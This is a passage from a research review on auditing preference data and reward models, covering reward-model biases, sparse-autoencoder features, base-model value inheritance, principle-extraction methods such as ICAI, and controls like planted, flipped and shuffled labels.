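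The researchers compared the models' rankings with those from EloEverything, a website where volunteers choose between pairs of things and concepts. Out of more than 7,000 items, the volunteers ranked "Black people" about 200th, while the reward models ranked it about 6,600th on average. The researchers suggest that such words appear disproportionately in rejected, unsafe responses, so the models learn to penalise the words themselves. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't check it against the data.

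Asking the opposite question helps to interpret a low score. In a search for answers of a few tokens, "Jews" appeared in some of the lowest-scoring answers to both the "greatest" and the "worst" question. If the model had learned to rate Jews negatively, the word should have scored well as an answer to the "worst" question. A low score on both looks more like a penalty for mentioning the group at all, which would still harm a chatbot trained on these scores.

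### Sparse features inside reward models

Token scores show what a reward model favours but not what it detects in a full-length response. To study what it detects, researchers have applied sparse autoencoders to models' internal activity. In an early example, *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023) trained small language models on known feedback, such as a reward for words with positive sentiment, so they could check what the models had learned against that feedback. In *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, Smith and Brinkmann looked for the features that most raised or lowered the scores of a reward model with 7 billion parameters. A commenter on the post found the features superficial, citing a penalty for web addresses. A superficial feature may still be an accurate finding about the data if annotators,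 or the models that wrote the responses, made web addresses a sign of a bad answer.

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built the features into the reward model, which they call SARM. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of a Llama 3 model, removed the later layers, and trained the rest on about 80,000 preferences. The reward is a weighted sum:

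r = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_M z_M

Each z is the strength of a feature in the response, and each w is that feature's learned weight. Features that GPT-4o described as calculation and programming (+0.00080) and ethical considerations (+0.00071) raise the reward, while features for offensive content (−0.00083) and harmful advice (−0.00088) lower it. Multiplying the weight of one safety feature by a constant raised scores for the targeted safe responses and hardly changed others. The largest version scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, slightly above GPT-4.1's 72.3, so using readable features didn't make it less accurate.

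The feature names still need checking. One of the printed examples for "ethical considerations" is an offer to answer any other questions, so the feature may partly detect polite closing lines. A small weight also doesn't prove that annotators were indifferent. Training also adjusted the layers below the features, so the model could have learned a preference by making a feature stronger or weaker instead of changing its weight.

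Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SparseRM*, leave the language model unchanged and compute a simpler quantity for each feature:

difference = share of preferred responses with the feature − share of rejected responses with it

SparseRM compares how often each feature is active in preferred and rejected responses. If a feature is active in 30% of preferred responses and 12% of rejected ones, the difference is 18 percentage points. SparseRM keeps the 128 features with the largest positive differences and the 128 with the largest negative ones, and trains a small network to turn them into a score. With about 1,000 labelled examples per task, it was the most accurate of the reward models tested on truthfulness and beat most of them on safety. *SAFER* (2025) ranks features similarly, by how differently they activate on preferred and rejected responses in safety data. The differences are more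 useful to an auditor than the final score because they describe the labelled responses directly. But they are only correlations, so they don't show what the annotators cared about.

### Trait directions and editable descriptions

An auditor who suspects a particular trait can also check the data for it before training. Persona vectors, which a team including Anthropic researchers introduced in 2025, are directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as sycophancy. The team found each direction by instructing a model to show the trait and then to avoid it, and subtracting the average activations in the second case from those in the first. To test a dataset, they measured how much further its responses lay along this direction than the model's own responses to the same prompts. Models trained on datasets with a larger difference tended to show more of the trait. For preference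 pairs, an auditor could compare the preferred responses with the rejected ones instead. Like a fixed list of traits, this method can find only the traits an auditor thinks to test for.

*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) describes a method that infers people's values from their choices without a preset list of values, and lets those people correct the result. A language model writes reasons for choosing each option in many pairs, then condenses them into 10 or 15 named dimensions, such as "privacy" for moral dilemmas. It also judges which options score higher on each dimension, and a regression finds the matching direction in an embedding space. The system then uses a person's choices to estimate a weight for each dimension. After each choice, it displays what it would infer, and the person can reject or change it.

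Wojtowicz and colleagues tested this on 450 people choosing between actions in moral dilemmas and 449 people choosing films. Each person made 20 choices. Predictions from the named dimensions were more accurate than predictions from the same number of random directions, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. Letting people keep or remove inferences raised accuracy by another 4.5 points for dilemmas but did not improve it for films (−0.7). Letting them pick from five levels added 2.3 points for dilemmas and 2.6 for films.

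Film participants who could keep or remove inferences clearly preferred the edited summaries of their tastes, although the edits hadn't improved the predictions. People's approval of a description is therefore weak evidence that it predicts what they choose. The method also fits new preference models instead of examining existing ones, and the researchers didn't test it with people choosing between chatbot responses. In an offline analysis of such responses, 15 dimensions captured only 6% of the variation between options, compared with about 15% for dilemmas and films.

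### Values inherited from the base model

The contrast between "love" and "freedom" came from the base models, the pretrained language models that the two reward models started from. The "love" model started from Gemma 2 and the "freedom" model from Llama 3.2, and the developer trained both on the same preference data. An auditor who took either list as a description of the annotators would have been describing the base model instead.

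Comparing the ten public reward models couldn't show how much the base model matters, because they also differed in size, developer and quality. When the 2025 study put all these factors into one regression, leaderboard rank explained most of the similarity between models, and the effect of the base model was small and uncertain.

A better test is to train several reward models and change one thing at a time. Suppose an auditor measures how far each model favours words about freedom over words about love, and gets these results:

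| | Dataset A | Dataset B |
|---|---|---|
| Llama base | +30 | +20 |
| Gemma base | −10 | −20 |

Changing the base model shifts the result by 40 points (down a column), while changing the dataset shifts it by 10 (across a row). An auditor with only the top-left model would have concluded that dataset A's annotators strongly favour freedom. The full table supports only the weaker claim that dataset A favours freedom more than dataset B does. If the gap between the datasets had differed between the two rows, the effect of the data would depend on the base model.

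In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from small Llama and Gemma models with identical settings. They used either 77,000 preferences from the Skywork dataset or samples of 13,000 to 106,000 preferences from Unified Feedback. They then compared the ranks of words about agency, such as "success" and "freedom", with those of words about communion, such as "love" and "family".

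Reward models built on Llama ranked agency words higher than those built on Gemma, which ranked communion words higher. During training on Skywork, the gap narrowed early, stabilised about a third of the way through, and never closed. The choice of dataset made little difference, but the amount of data did, and reducing the gap substantially took roughly 100,000 pairs. Even that did not close the gap between either family and reward models built on Qwen. Two public reward models trained on more than 630,000 preferences still differed strikingly, although their training method deliberately preserves more of the base model.

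These findings also limit what SARM's weights can show about annotators. SARM was built on Llama and trained on a version of Skywork, so some of its apparent values may come from Llama rather than the data. Training the same design on a Gemma base would help to separate the base model's influence from the data's.

Another control is to compare a model with its own starting point. Christian and colleagues devised a score for the difference between two language models' answers to the same question:

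score = ½(p + q) × (log q − log p)

Here p and q are the probabilities that the first and second models assign to a word. If "freedom" goes from 10% in the first model to 30% in the second, its score is about 0.22. A junk token that goes from one in a billion to one in ten million has a larger relative increase, but its score is almost zero because both models almost never produce it. When the researchers compared Gemma with Llama in this way, before any reward modelling, "Freedom" ranked first and "Love" ranked last apart from a formatting symbol.

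The score was also tested on a Gemma model deliberately trained to favour ten words about authority, and it recovered those words better than the alternatives tested. An auditor with access to a language model from before and after preference training could use the same comparison to find what the training changed, without mistaking the base model's existing preferences for the annotators'.

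## Does a list of principles determine the judgements?

Clifford and colleagues argue that a list of principles isn't yet a rule. It doesn't determine which consideration takes priority when two conflict, or what to do when none applies. Whatever settles these points supplies part of the rule behind the data, so an auditor who has only the list doesn't have the whole rule.

They therefore distinguish three roles in methods like ICAI. The discoverer proposes principles, the applier casts each principle's vote on a pair, and the executor turns the principles or their votes into one final choice. One language model often fills all three roles, which makes the executor's contribution easy to overlook.

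Take the question about South Africa's president again, with the correct, cautious answer as A and "Jacob Zuma" as B. Suppose an auditor has extracted three principles and knows how accurate each was on other pairs:

| Select the response that is… | Accuracy | Vote on this pair |
|---|---|---|
| more truthful | 80% | A |
| more concise | 60% | B |
| more direct | 55% | B |

A majority vote picks B by two to one. A priority vote, which follows the most accurate principle that applies, picks A. A weighted vote could pick either, depending on the weights. An LLM judge given the three principles would probably pick A, but its choice wouldn't show whether it put truthfulness first or ignored the list and relied on its existing knowledge of the right answer.

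*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes how Constitutional AI training avoids combining principles. The model judges each pair by one principle drawn at random, so here A would win one time in three. The paper also points out that legal systems settle such conflicts with hierarchies. In the United States, for example, federal law overrides conflicting state law. ICAI orders its principles by net score, but its prompt doesn't tell the executor to treat that order as a ranking.

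### How much the executor matters

To measure the executor's influence, Clifford and colleagues ran ICAI on three datasets (PRISM, AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena) with six models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, giving 18 combinations. For each combination, they selected 30 principles using the training pairs, then had five executors label the same unseen pairs. The executors were an LLM judge, a majority vote, a priority vote, a decision tree and a set of boosted trees, which adds up the outputs of many small trees. The table gives average percentages, with results for the revised method, ICAI+, on the right.

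| Executor | ICAI: accuracy | ICAI: agreement with LLM judge | ICAI+: accuracy | ICAI+: agreement with LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | 64.5 | – | 65.5 | – |
| Majority vote | 60.7 | 73.4 | 64.6 | 78.4 |
| Priority vote | 60.1 | 71.0 | 62.5 | 75.2 |
| Boosted trees | 61.3 | 72.8 | 64.6 | 76.5 |
| Decision tree | 58.0 | 67.3 | 62.3 | 74.8 |

With the same ICAI principles, the LLM judge and the majority vote chose different responses in 26.6% of pairs. In each of these pairs, exactly one of them matched the original label. The gap in accuracy implies that the judge matched the label in only 57% of the disagreements (15.2% of all pairs, compared with 11.4% for the majority vote). Neither method is clearly the correct way to apply the principles.

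Clifford and colleagues suggest that the judge does better because it can interpret vague wording, add criteria that the list lacks and settle conflicts using its own preferences. This raises accuracy but makes the list a worse explanation, since some of the accuracy comes from the judge. Findeis and colleagues had already acknowledged that their main prompt relies on the model's knowledge of human preferences to fill gaps in the constitution.

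The judge had other advantages too. In the prompts that Clifford and colleagues print, it receives the user's question along with the responses, while the applier receives only the responses. The majority vote was also based on only about five votes per pair, because the 30 ICAI principles each covered about 17% of unseen pairs on average. Ties went to response A. Finally, selecting principles for their effect on the majority vote had led to some overfitting. When the researchers selected them by net score instead, the judge's lead on unseen pairs shrank from 3.0 points to 1.4. The 26.6% therefore reflects these differences as well as ambiguity in the list.

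### Why a small decision tree can't count votes

A small decision tree can't reproduce a majority vote, although a tree seems a good executor for an audit because anyone can follow it. Following a tree means checking one principle's vote, taking the matching branch, and repeating this with other principles until a branch ends in a decision.

Suppose 29 principles each vote for A or B, and the majority wins. The tree can't safely answer A until it has checked 15 votes for A, because the remaining votes might all be for B. That leaves at most 14 votes unchecked, so each endpoint that answers A covers at most 2¹⁴, or 16,384, patterns of votes. A wins in 2²⁸ patterns, so the tree needs at least 2²⁸ / 2¹⁴ = 16,384 such endpoints. The largest training set in the experiment had 800 pairs. For a priority vote, the tree needs at most 59 endpoints, because it can stop at the first principle that applies.

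Developers keep trees small to make them readable and to stop them memorising noise. The proof suggests that this pushes a tree towards something like a priority list. The experimental results fit this, since with ICAI principles the tree matched the priority vote on 83.6% of pairs and the majority vote on 74.7%. An auditor therefore can't infer from truthfulness at the top of a small tree that annotators put truthfulness first. They may have weighed many considerations together, which the tree was too small to represent. Boosted trees can count better because they sum many trees, and they did about as well as the majority vote.

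### Do criteria add up?

Majority votes and weighted sums assume that a criterion's contribution doesn't depend on the other criteria. So do many of the regressions that auditors use to measure traits, and most training with rubrics, where the default is to sum or average the scores on all criteria, according to *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026). Equal weights don't give criteria equal influence, because an LLM judge may separate good from bad answers by a wide margin on one criterion and a narrow one on another. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) adds that equal weights treat a judgement about tone as if it were as reliable as a check on length.

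People often don't add up criteria in this way. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the public about which of two patients should receive a kidney. Ten used thresholds or other non-linear rules. Some cared whether a patient had any dependants but not how many, and some counted time on the waiting list only once it reached about five years. Others ignored small differences or suggested using certain features only to break ties. We can't tell from twenty interviews about kidneys how often annotators of chatbot answers think like this, but an annotator might plausibly ignore tone unless one answer is rude.

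Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, studied the errors a model makes when it adds up scores on separate criteria but the evaluator doesn't. They assume only that a better score on one criterion never lowers the overall score. Suppose an evaluator prefers scores of (1, 2) on two criteria to scores of (2, 1). A linear model can fit this preference only by giving the second criterion more weight, so it must also rank (2, 3) above (3, 2), but the evaluator may not. Kitch and Shah prove that for some evaluators, even the best additive model with interaction terms errs by at least a fixed amount, however much data it has. The theorem doesn't give the size of that amount.

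The weights can also mislead. Suppose an annotator approves only answers that are both accurate and polite, and the data contain 40 answers that are both, 40 that are accurate but rude, 10 that are polite but inaccurate and 40 that are neither. An ordinary linear regression gives politeness a weight of 0.71 and accuracy a weight of 0.29, although the annotator treats the two identically. The weights differ because 40 of the rejected answers are accurate and only 10 are polite. Kitch and Shah prove that this kind of imbalance can even reverse the order of two criteria that differ in importance.

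How much this matters depends on the purpose. In simulations where the lowest weighted criterion set the overall score, linear regression, which adds up weighted criteria, had an average error about 1.2 times that of Kitch and Shah's more flexible method with 50 examples and over 13 times with 1,000. On real hotel ratings from Tripadvisor, the flexible method removed up to 69% of the avoidable error, but the gain was modest compared with the noise in the ratings. Adding up criteria may therefore do little harm when a developer only wants to predict labels, but it could be far more misleading to an auditor who reads the weights as a statement of what people value.

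*From Structure to Validity* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of combining rubric scores, keeping the criteria and the judgements on them the same, and also found small effects on prediction. For each of two judge models, the four accuracies were within 2 points of each other. All four methods were weighted sums, so the test didn't include thresholds or priorities. Methods with similar accuracy can also choose different responses. In the experiment with ICAI principles, the majority vote and the boosted trees differed by only 0.6 points in accuracy but disagreed on about one pair in five.

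### Building the exceptions into the principles

If the executor has to supply whatever the list leaves out, a better list should leave it less to supply. ICAI+ tries to achieve this by changing only how the discoverer produces principles. It works as follows:

1. The discoverer proposes principles from labelled pairs, as in ICAI.
2. The applier tests each principle on up to 100 training pairs. ICAI+ drops a principle early if it almost never applies (in most runs, to less than 2% of pairs) or if its accuracy falls below a minimum, usually 55%.
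3. If a principle's accuracy is mediocre, usually between 55% and 65%, the discoverer sees pairs where it succeeded and pairs where it failed, and rewrites it with clearer wording, conditions or exceptions.
4. The rewritten principle goes back into the pool for testing, and the process continues until 50 principles have passed.

One resulting principle favours concrete details "except when the prompt requests brevity or a simplified format". The exception settles in advance a conflict between detail and brevity that ICAI would have left to the executor. But an applier that receives only the two responses has to guess what the prompt requested.

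ICAI+ principles applied much more often, to about 50% of unseen pairs on average, so a majority vote had about 15 votes per pair instead of five. The majority vote's accuracy rose from 60.7% to 64.6%, close to the LLM judge's 65.5%, and the two agreed on 78.4% of pairs instead of 73.4%. Filtering doesn't seem to explain all of this, because a majority vote of ten rewritten principles was more accurate than a vote of ten principles that had passed the filter without rewriting.

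By using a majority vote, an auditor can trace every decision to particular votes, with a loss of about one point of accuracy. But the label still depends on the executor in more than a fifth of pairs. Clifford and colleagues suggest flagging these pairs so that people can inspect them or revise the principles before anyone trains on the data.

### Different models apply the same principle differently

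The votes also depend on which model applies the principles. Clifford and colleagues took ten principles from each of the six discoverers and had all six models apply them. When two models both considered a principle applicable, they agreed on which response it favoured about 73% of the time. A single model that applied the same principles again agreed with itself 80.5% of the time, even with the randomness of its output set to zero. Inconsistency within a single model therefore accounts for most of the 27% disagreement between models, and differences between the models account for about 8 points.

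Agreement also differed widely between strong and weak models. On ICAI principles, GPT-4o agreed with DeepSeek v3.1 79.9% of the time, about as often as a typical model agreed with itself. GPT-5.4-nano, the weakest of the six, agreed with the others only 65–67% of the time. The figures for individual pairs are uncertain because they come from only three datasets, but they suggest that an auditor can reduce disagreement by not using very small models to apply the principles. With ICAI+ principles, models agreed on votes about as often as with ICAI principles (73.0%, compared with 72.2%) but slightly less often on whether a principle applied (80.9%, compared with 82.8%), perhaps because exceptions make a principle harder to apply.

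Work on rubrics and constitutions has found similar disagreement. In *Autorubric* (2026), two LLM judges checked 931 written criteria against reports from three AI research tools and agreed on 75% to 83% of verdicts, depending on the tool. A study by He and colleagues had five open-weight models decide whether responses complied with 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. One dissenter out of five is a lenient threshold, but the share was over 85% for a rule about showing a desire "solely for humanity's benefit".

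He and colleagues also rewrote five rules to reduce disagreement among 12 ways of reading them, each modelled on a method of legal interpretation. One rule required responses to "discourage and oppose" torture and other cruelty. The rewritten version required them not to "promote or condone" such cruelty, and disagreement fell by about nine-tenths. A soup recipe clearly satisfies the new rule, but readers could disagree about whether it satisfies the old one. The rewrite seems to have made the rule easier to apply partly by requiring less, although most of the seven people who compared the two versions didn't consider the change in meaning substantial. Models can therefore come to agree more about a principle even as its meaning moves away from what its authors intended.

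### The transfer to Claude

An earlier result looks more encouraging. Findeis and colleagues flipped the labels on AlpacaEval pairs, used GPT-4o to extract a constitution from them, and gave it to two Claude models, which they tested on 65 unseen pairs. Claude 3 Opus reproduced 58.9% of the flipped labels with the constitution and 24.2% without it. Claude 3 Haiku reproduced 59.7% with it and 36.9% without, and GPT-4o itself reproduced 70.0% and 26.2%. The researchers concluded that the constitution transferred well, with some loss.

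This conflicts less with the later findings than it seems to, because Findeis and colleagues measured whether a constitution moves another model's choices towards the labels, while Clifford and colleagues measured whether two models give a principle the same vote. Given their accuracies, GPT-4o and Opus could have chosen the same response in anywhere from 29% to 89% of pairs, so the accuracies are weak evidence of whether the models understood the principles in the same way.

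The flipped labels also made it easier for a constitution to help. Constitutions from this experiment included principles such as preferring the response with "incorrect or nonsensical logic". A model can infer from a few of these that it should pick the worse response, and do so even where no principle applies. Findeis and colleagues suggest that such principles may bring out an "opposite persona". Two models could both infer that they should pick the worse response and still disagree about an individual principle. With ordinary labels, a constitution has to convey finer distinctions, which may not transfer as well.

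Transfer also depended on the receiving model. When Findeis and colleagues gave GPT-4o's constitutions for flipped labels to GPT-3.5 Turbo, it reproduced only 39.5% of the labels, barely more than the 35.9% it reproduced without them. An auditor would therefore need to test a constitution on each new model, even if it worked well with another model family.

### Different discoverers, different explanations

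Different models also propose different principles from the same data. Clifford and colleagues compared two ICAI runs on PRISM, one with DeepSeek v3.1 in every role and the other with GPT-4o-mini. An LLM judge applying the two constitutions reproduced almost the same share of unseen labels, 65.7% and 66.0%. But the first ten principles in each had little in common. DeepSeek's list favoured responses that showed understanding of the user's concern, considered relationships and fully embodied a character. GPT-4o-mini's favoured responses that invited the user to say more, gave practical advice on cash flow and avoided mentioning earlier recipe failures.

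The researchers chose these two runs for their very similar accuracies, to show that accuracy can't identify a single correct explanation. An auditor with only the first list might report that PRISM's participants valued empathy, while one with only the second might report that they valued practical help.

However, the lists may not be equally good. With a majority vote making the choice, DeepSeek's principles reproduced 65.2% of the labels and GPT-4o-mini's reproduced 60.8%. The models applying the principles also differed, so the lists may not explain the whole gap. Still, the LLM judge apparently added little to DeepSeek's votes and about five points to GPT-4o-mini's. Principles about recipe failures and cash flow don't apply to most conversations, and a judge that has to choose anyway must use its own preferences.

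## How can auditors tell the data's values from the extractor's?

Language models learn during training what people usually prefer. If an auditor shows a model the two answers about South Africa's president and marks the longer one as preferred, the model will probably suggest that the annotator valued accuracy, caution and helpfulness. Those guesses are sensible, but the model could have made them without seeing which answer was preferred, or if the annotator had chosen at random.

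This prior knowledge can enter an audit at any stage. A discoverer can propose principles it would have proposed without seeing the data, and an executor can reproduce labels by choosing the responses it would have chosen anyway. The applier's influence is harder to notice. In one sample of AlpacaEval pairs, GPT-4o without any principles chose the same response as the human annotators 72.6% of the time. Suppose that GPT-4o, when asked which response is more empathetic, picks the one it would have chosen without the principle. "Select the more empathetic response" would then have an accuracy of about 73%, as would any other principle that names a desirable quality, even if no annotator had considered empathy. Real appliers probably aren't this crude, but in Feedback Forensics Gemini's marks for correctness tended to correlate with its marks for formatting and confidence.

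Checking a principle against the label it came from gives little protection. In *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), a language model writes a rubric for each pair, and a verifier then checks that the rubric leads back to the original label. The paper calls this a "weak safeguard" against the model's own biases. A verifier that would choose the preferred response without the rubric will pass almost any rubric. *Open Rubric System* (2026) adds that criteria can inherit artefacts when the model writing them has been shown which response won.

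### Giving the model no principles

The minimum control is to have the same executor label the same unseen pairs without a constitution. Findeis and colleagues did this on AlpacaEval, with the original labels and with every label flipped. They also tested a method adapted from PopAlign, in which the model writes its own principles for each pair without seeing a label. The figures are averages over six runs on 65 unseen pairs.

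| What GPT-4o used | Original labels reproduced | Flipped labels reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| No principles | 72.6% | 26.9% |
| A constitution extracted from 65 other pairs | 68.5% | 66.4% |
| Principles it wrote without seeing labels | 69.1% | 30.2% |
| No principles, with its choices inverted | 28.0% | 72.3% |

On the original labels, the first three rows differ by less than three pairs out of 65. An auditor who reported only that the constitution reproduced 68.5% of unseen labels, compared with 50% for guessing, would make the extraction look successful when it had added nothing to the model's predictions. Reading the principles wouldn't reveal this either. Without labels, GPT-4o wrote a principle asking for responses that are "accurate, relevant, and provide clear and practical information", which would fit easily into an ICAI constitution.

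The tie doesn't prove the extracted constitution wrong. If the annotators' values matched GPT-4o's, even a perfect description of their standards couldn't improve the model's predictions much. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that preferences close to the model's are hard to test.

Removing the principles also changes the instructions, because the default prompt asks for the better output, while the constitutional one instructs the model to choose at random when no rule applies. A fairer comparison keeps the constitutional prompt but substitutes irrelevant principles, as Henneking and Beger did with their constitution about pets. A model that followed the instructions should have scored about 50% with that constitution, but the model they tested scored 62.5% on their planted data. They suggest that it tended to avoid harmful responses even though they had told it to set its own judgement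 aside.

On ordinary harmlessness pairs, ICAI's constitution beat the one about pets by only about 20 pairs in 500. If the two constitutions led the judge to different choices in a quarter of the pairs, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 7% of the time. So it isn't clear that ICAI had learned anything from those labels.

Auditors can also use a human-written rubric as an upper reference point. *RubricBench* (2026) compares judges given no rubric, a rubric they generated themselves, and a rubric written by people. If the human rubric barely improves on no rubric, the data or the model applying the rubric may be limiting the score, so a poor result for an extracted constitution is weak evidence of a bad extraction.

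### Planting known rules

Nobody knows which rules real annotators followed. Findeis and colleagues avoided this problem by building three sets of 30 pairs. Each set used three known rules, with ten pairs per rule. The neutral set's rules concerned cats and dogs, blue and green T-shirts, and lemon and raspberry ice cream. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the texts, such as two funny stories about a person and a pet, one with a cat and one with a dog. Another set favoured truthful, helpful and polite answers, and the last reversed those labels.

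Without principles, GPT-3.5 Turbo reproduced 37.8% of the neutral labels, all of the labels that favoured good answers and none of the reversed ones. With extracted constitutions, it reproduced 84–92% of the labels in each set. The results on the neutral and reversed sets show that ICAI can find rules the model wouldn't have followed by default. The set that favoured good answers couldn't show an improvement, because the model already reproduced every label without principles.

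These results are less precise than results from 30 independent pairs would be, because the pairs test only three rules. A model with fixed but arbitrary preferences about pets, colours and ice cream would tend to get all ten pairs for a rule right or all ten wrong. It would have a 50% chance of matching at least two of the three rules, and so of scoring 67% or more. PairRM, a small reward model without access to the neutral labels, scored 73.3%, the same as the worst of ICAI's six runs. Findeis and colleagues also tested the constitutions on the same pairs they had used to extract them.

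The published answer used to check an extractor may also be wrong. The paper describes the colour rule as favouring green over blue, but the best constitution for this set has two principles about blue and none about green, and it still reproduced 29 of the 30 labels. If the labels had favoured green, a model following those principles should have got most of the T-shirt pairs wrong. The paper's description is probably reversed, and the data favoured blue. The prompts used to generate the data also list blue first, in the same position as cats and lemon. Anyone grading the extractor against the published answer would have marked a correct principle wrong.

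A constitution can predict the labels without naming the rule behind them. The worst constitution favoured responses about "stability and confidence in clothing choice" and a "tangy treat", which only hint at the colour and the flavour. An auditor should therefore also compare the principles' wording with the planted rules. When Henneking and Beger had a language model do this, it gave their irrelevant constitution 2.2 out of 10, less than half the score of any extracted one, so the grader could at least distinguish related principles from unrelated ones.

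Planted rules are usually easier to find than real ones, because a single rule settles each pair and the labels contain no mistakes. *Hypothesis Generation via LLM-Automated Language Bias for ILP* (2025), which tests whether language models can discover logical rules, makes the task harder by combining up to three rules, wording the same fact in different ways and flipping some training labels at random, while keeping the test labels clean. One method using GPT-4o scored 96.7% on one of the paper's two datasets and 50.0% on the other, so passing one planted test may be weak evidence that an extractor will work on another dataset. Auditors would learn more by planting a rule at several strengths in some of the real pairs under audit and finding the weakest version that the extractor still detects.

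Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) also need to be tested on data with planted features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four SAE designs on synthetic data built from known features. Three of the designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, although their reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the right features.

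Readable features aren't enough to show that the values came from the data either. On real model activations, Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with versions that had their feature directions or activation patterns fixed at random values. The random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability and the trained ones 0.90. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that SAEs could also get similar interpretability scores on a trained language model and on one with random weights.

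WIMHF's SAEs are much smaller and work on text embeddings, so these results may not carry over. Its features also had clearly better names than principal components or individual embedding dimensions. But the comparison didn't include an SAE with random directions, which would be a useful addition.

### Flipping the labels

Flipping every label reverses the annotators' apparent preferences without changing the texts. An extractor that only reproduces common preferences should then score poorly, and PopAlign's principles scored 30.2%. ICAI's constitutions raised GPT-4o's score from 26.9% to 66.4%. When Findeis and colleagues repeated the experiment with 324 pairs for extraction and 324 for testing, the score rose from 33.8% to 61.5%. This is their strongest evidence that a constitution can contain information from the labels.

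A constitution may reproduce flipped labels without capturing much about the data's values, because it could do well just by leading the model to choose the worse response. Inverting GPT-4o's default choices reproduced 72.3% of the flipped labels, more than the constitution did. On the larger set, inversion would have reproduced about 66%, again more than the constitution. The results also varied a lot on the smaller set, where the six runs ranged from 53.8% to 72.3%.

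One of ICAI's two generation prompts gives the discoverer the hint that the annotator was looking for bad responses. That hint doesn't explain ICAI's result on flipped AlpacaEval labels, because ICAI did almost as well on them without that prompt.

A poor score doesn't necessarily mean that extraction failed. With GPT-4o's constitutions, GPT-3.5 Turbo still did worse than guessing on the smaller set. On the larger set, it reproduced 54.2% of the flipped labels, compared with 45.8% without principles. GPT-4o could use the same constitutions, so the problem was probably GPT-3.5 Turbo's ability to apply them.

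An auditor could run a stricter test by reversing the labels only for questions about one subject, such as health. A model that always picks the worse response would then fail on every other subject, so a successful constitution would have to specify where the reversal applies.

### Shuffling the labels

Flipped labels still follow a rule, so an auditor can also test the extractor on random labels, tossing a coin for each pair to decide which response to mark as preferred. No principle then explains the choices, and a good extractor should report that it found none. An extractor that still returns a confident constitution must have drawn it from its own biases or from chance.

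No published study appears to have run ICAI, WIMHF or a similar extractor on shuffled preference labels, although the test is simple and addresses the main doubt about these methods.

Related experiments suggest that an extractor may report patterns that aren't in the data. *The Idola Tribus of AI* (Ishikawa, Todo and colleagues, 2025) asked five language models to explain the regularity in short series of numbers. For 100 random series, such as 2, 33, 9, 25, 51, an answer was acceptable if it gave a rule that fitted the numbers or said that the series was random. OpenAI's o3 gave an acceptable answer 52% of the time, o4-mini 43%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 31%, GPT-4.1 8% and Llama 3.3 never. In most other cases, the models described patterns that the numbers didn't follow.

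These models are now old, and o3 graded all the answers, including its own. The prompt also implied that a regularity existed. But ICAI's prompts do too, since they call for a set number of rules that may explain the choice, with no option to answer that no rule is apparent. Adding that option would be an easy improvement.

The labels on examples in a prompt can affect a language model's predictions. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) replaced these labels with random ones, which almost always made predictions worse where the correct labels had been helping. But a model's prior knowledge can override the labels. *Prompting Language Models for Linguistic Structure* (2022) swapped the names of grammatical categories in the examples, and in 61.4% of its mistakes GPT-NeoX gave the true category instead of the swapped one. Both studies used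 models far weaker than today's, so an auditor would need to measure how a current extractor behaves.

After shuffling the labels, an auditor needs to rerun only the steps that depend on them. WIMHF's SAE never uses the labels, so the auditor can keep its features and rerun only the final regressions. With a fixed list of traits, the auditor can likewise keep the applier's votes. For each pair, let d be +1 if the vote matches the label, −1 if it doesn't and 0 if there is no vote. When chance agreement is 0.5, the average of d is the trait's strength. Reversing the sign of each d at random simulates labels unrelated to the trait.

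*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) uses this sign-flip test on other paired data and computes

p = (1 + number of shuffles at least as extreme as the real result) / (B + 1)

where B is the number of shuffles. Adding 1 prevents the test from reporting a probability of exactly zero, which no finite number of shuffles could justify.

*Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) comes closest to a shuffle test on preference data. It studies language models' own choices between pairs of items. The researchers put the items in a random order 25,000 times, each time using that order to decide the same comparisons and recording how often each feature won. Shuffling the order rather than the individual choices accounts for the same items recurring in many comparisons. But the researchers had fixed the features in advance,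 so the test couldn't show whether a tool for discovering principles would invent them.

ICAI's discoverer has access to the labels, so an auditor has to rerun the whole procedure on each shuffled dataset. *Same Evidence, Different Target* (2026), which trains classifiers on language models' internal states, has a suitable design. In one of its tests, it repeats the selection of settings for each of 1,000 shuffles, so the shuffled results also include any advantage gained from that selection. It also shuffles labels within groups of related examples.

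Far fewer reruns can be enough. With 19 shuffles, p is 1/20, or 0.05, if the real data beat them all. Findeis and colleagues estimated that each run of their main AlpacaEval experiment cost $2.20, so 19 reruns would cost about $42.

Comparing the text of the principles extracted from real and shuffled labels is more revealing than comparing accuracy, because any principle that appears in both runs may come from the extractor. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to recognise three categories. Their average accuracy was between 0.69 and 0.91 with the real labels and 0.332 with shuffled training labels, almost exactly the one-third expected from guessing. An extractor's accuracy on new coin-toss labels would also be at chance, about 50%, however many principles it had invented, so accuracy wouldn't show whether it had invented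 any.

A constitution extracted from shuffled labels would also make a better placebo than one about pets, because it would match a real constitution in style and subject matter but contain no information about the annotators' choices. If the executor reproduced the real labels equally well with either constitution, the real one would have no demonstrated advantage.

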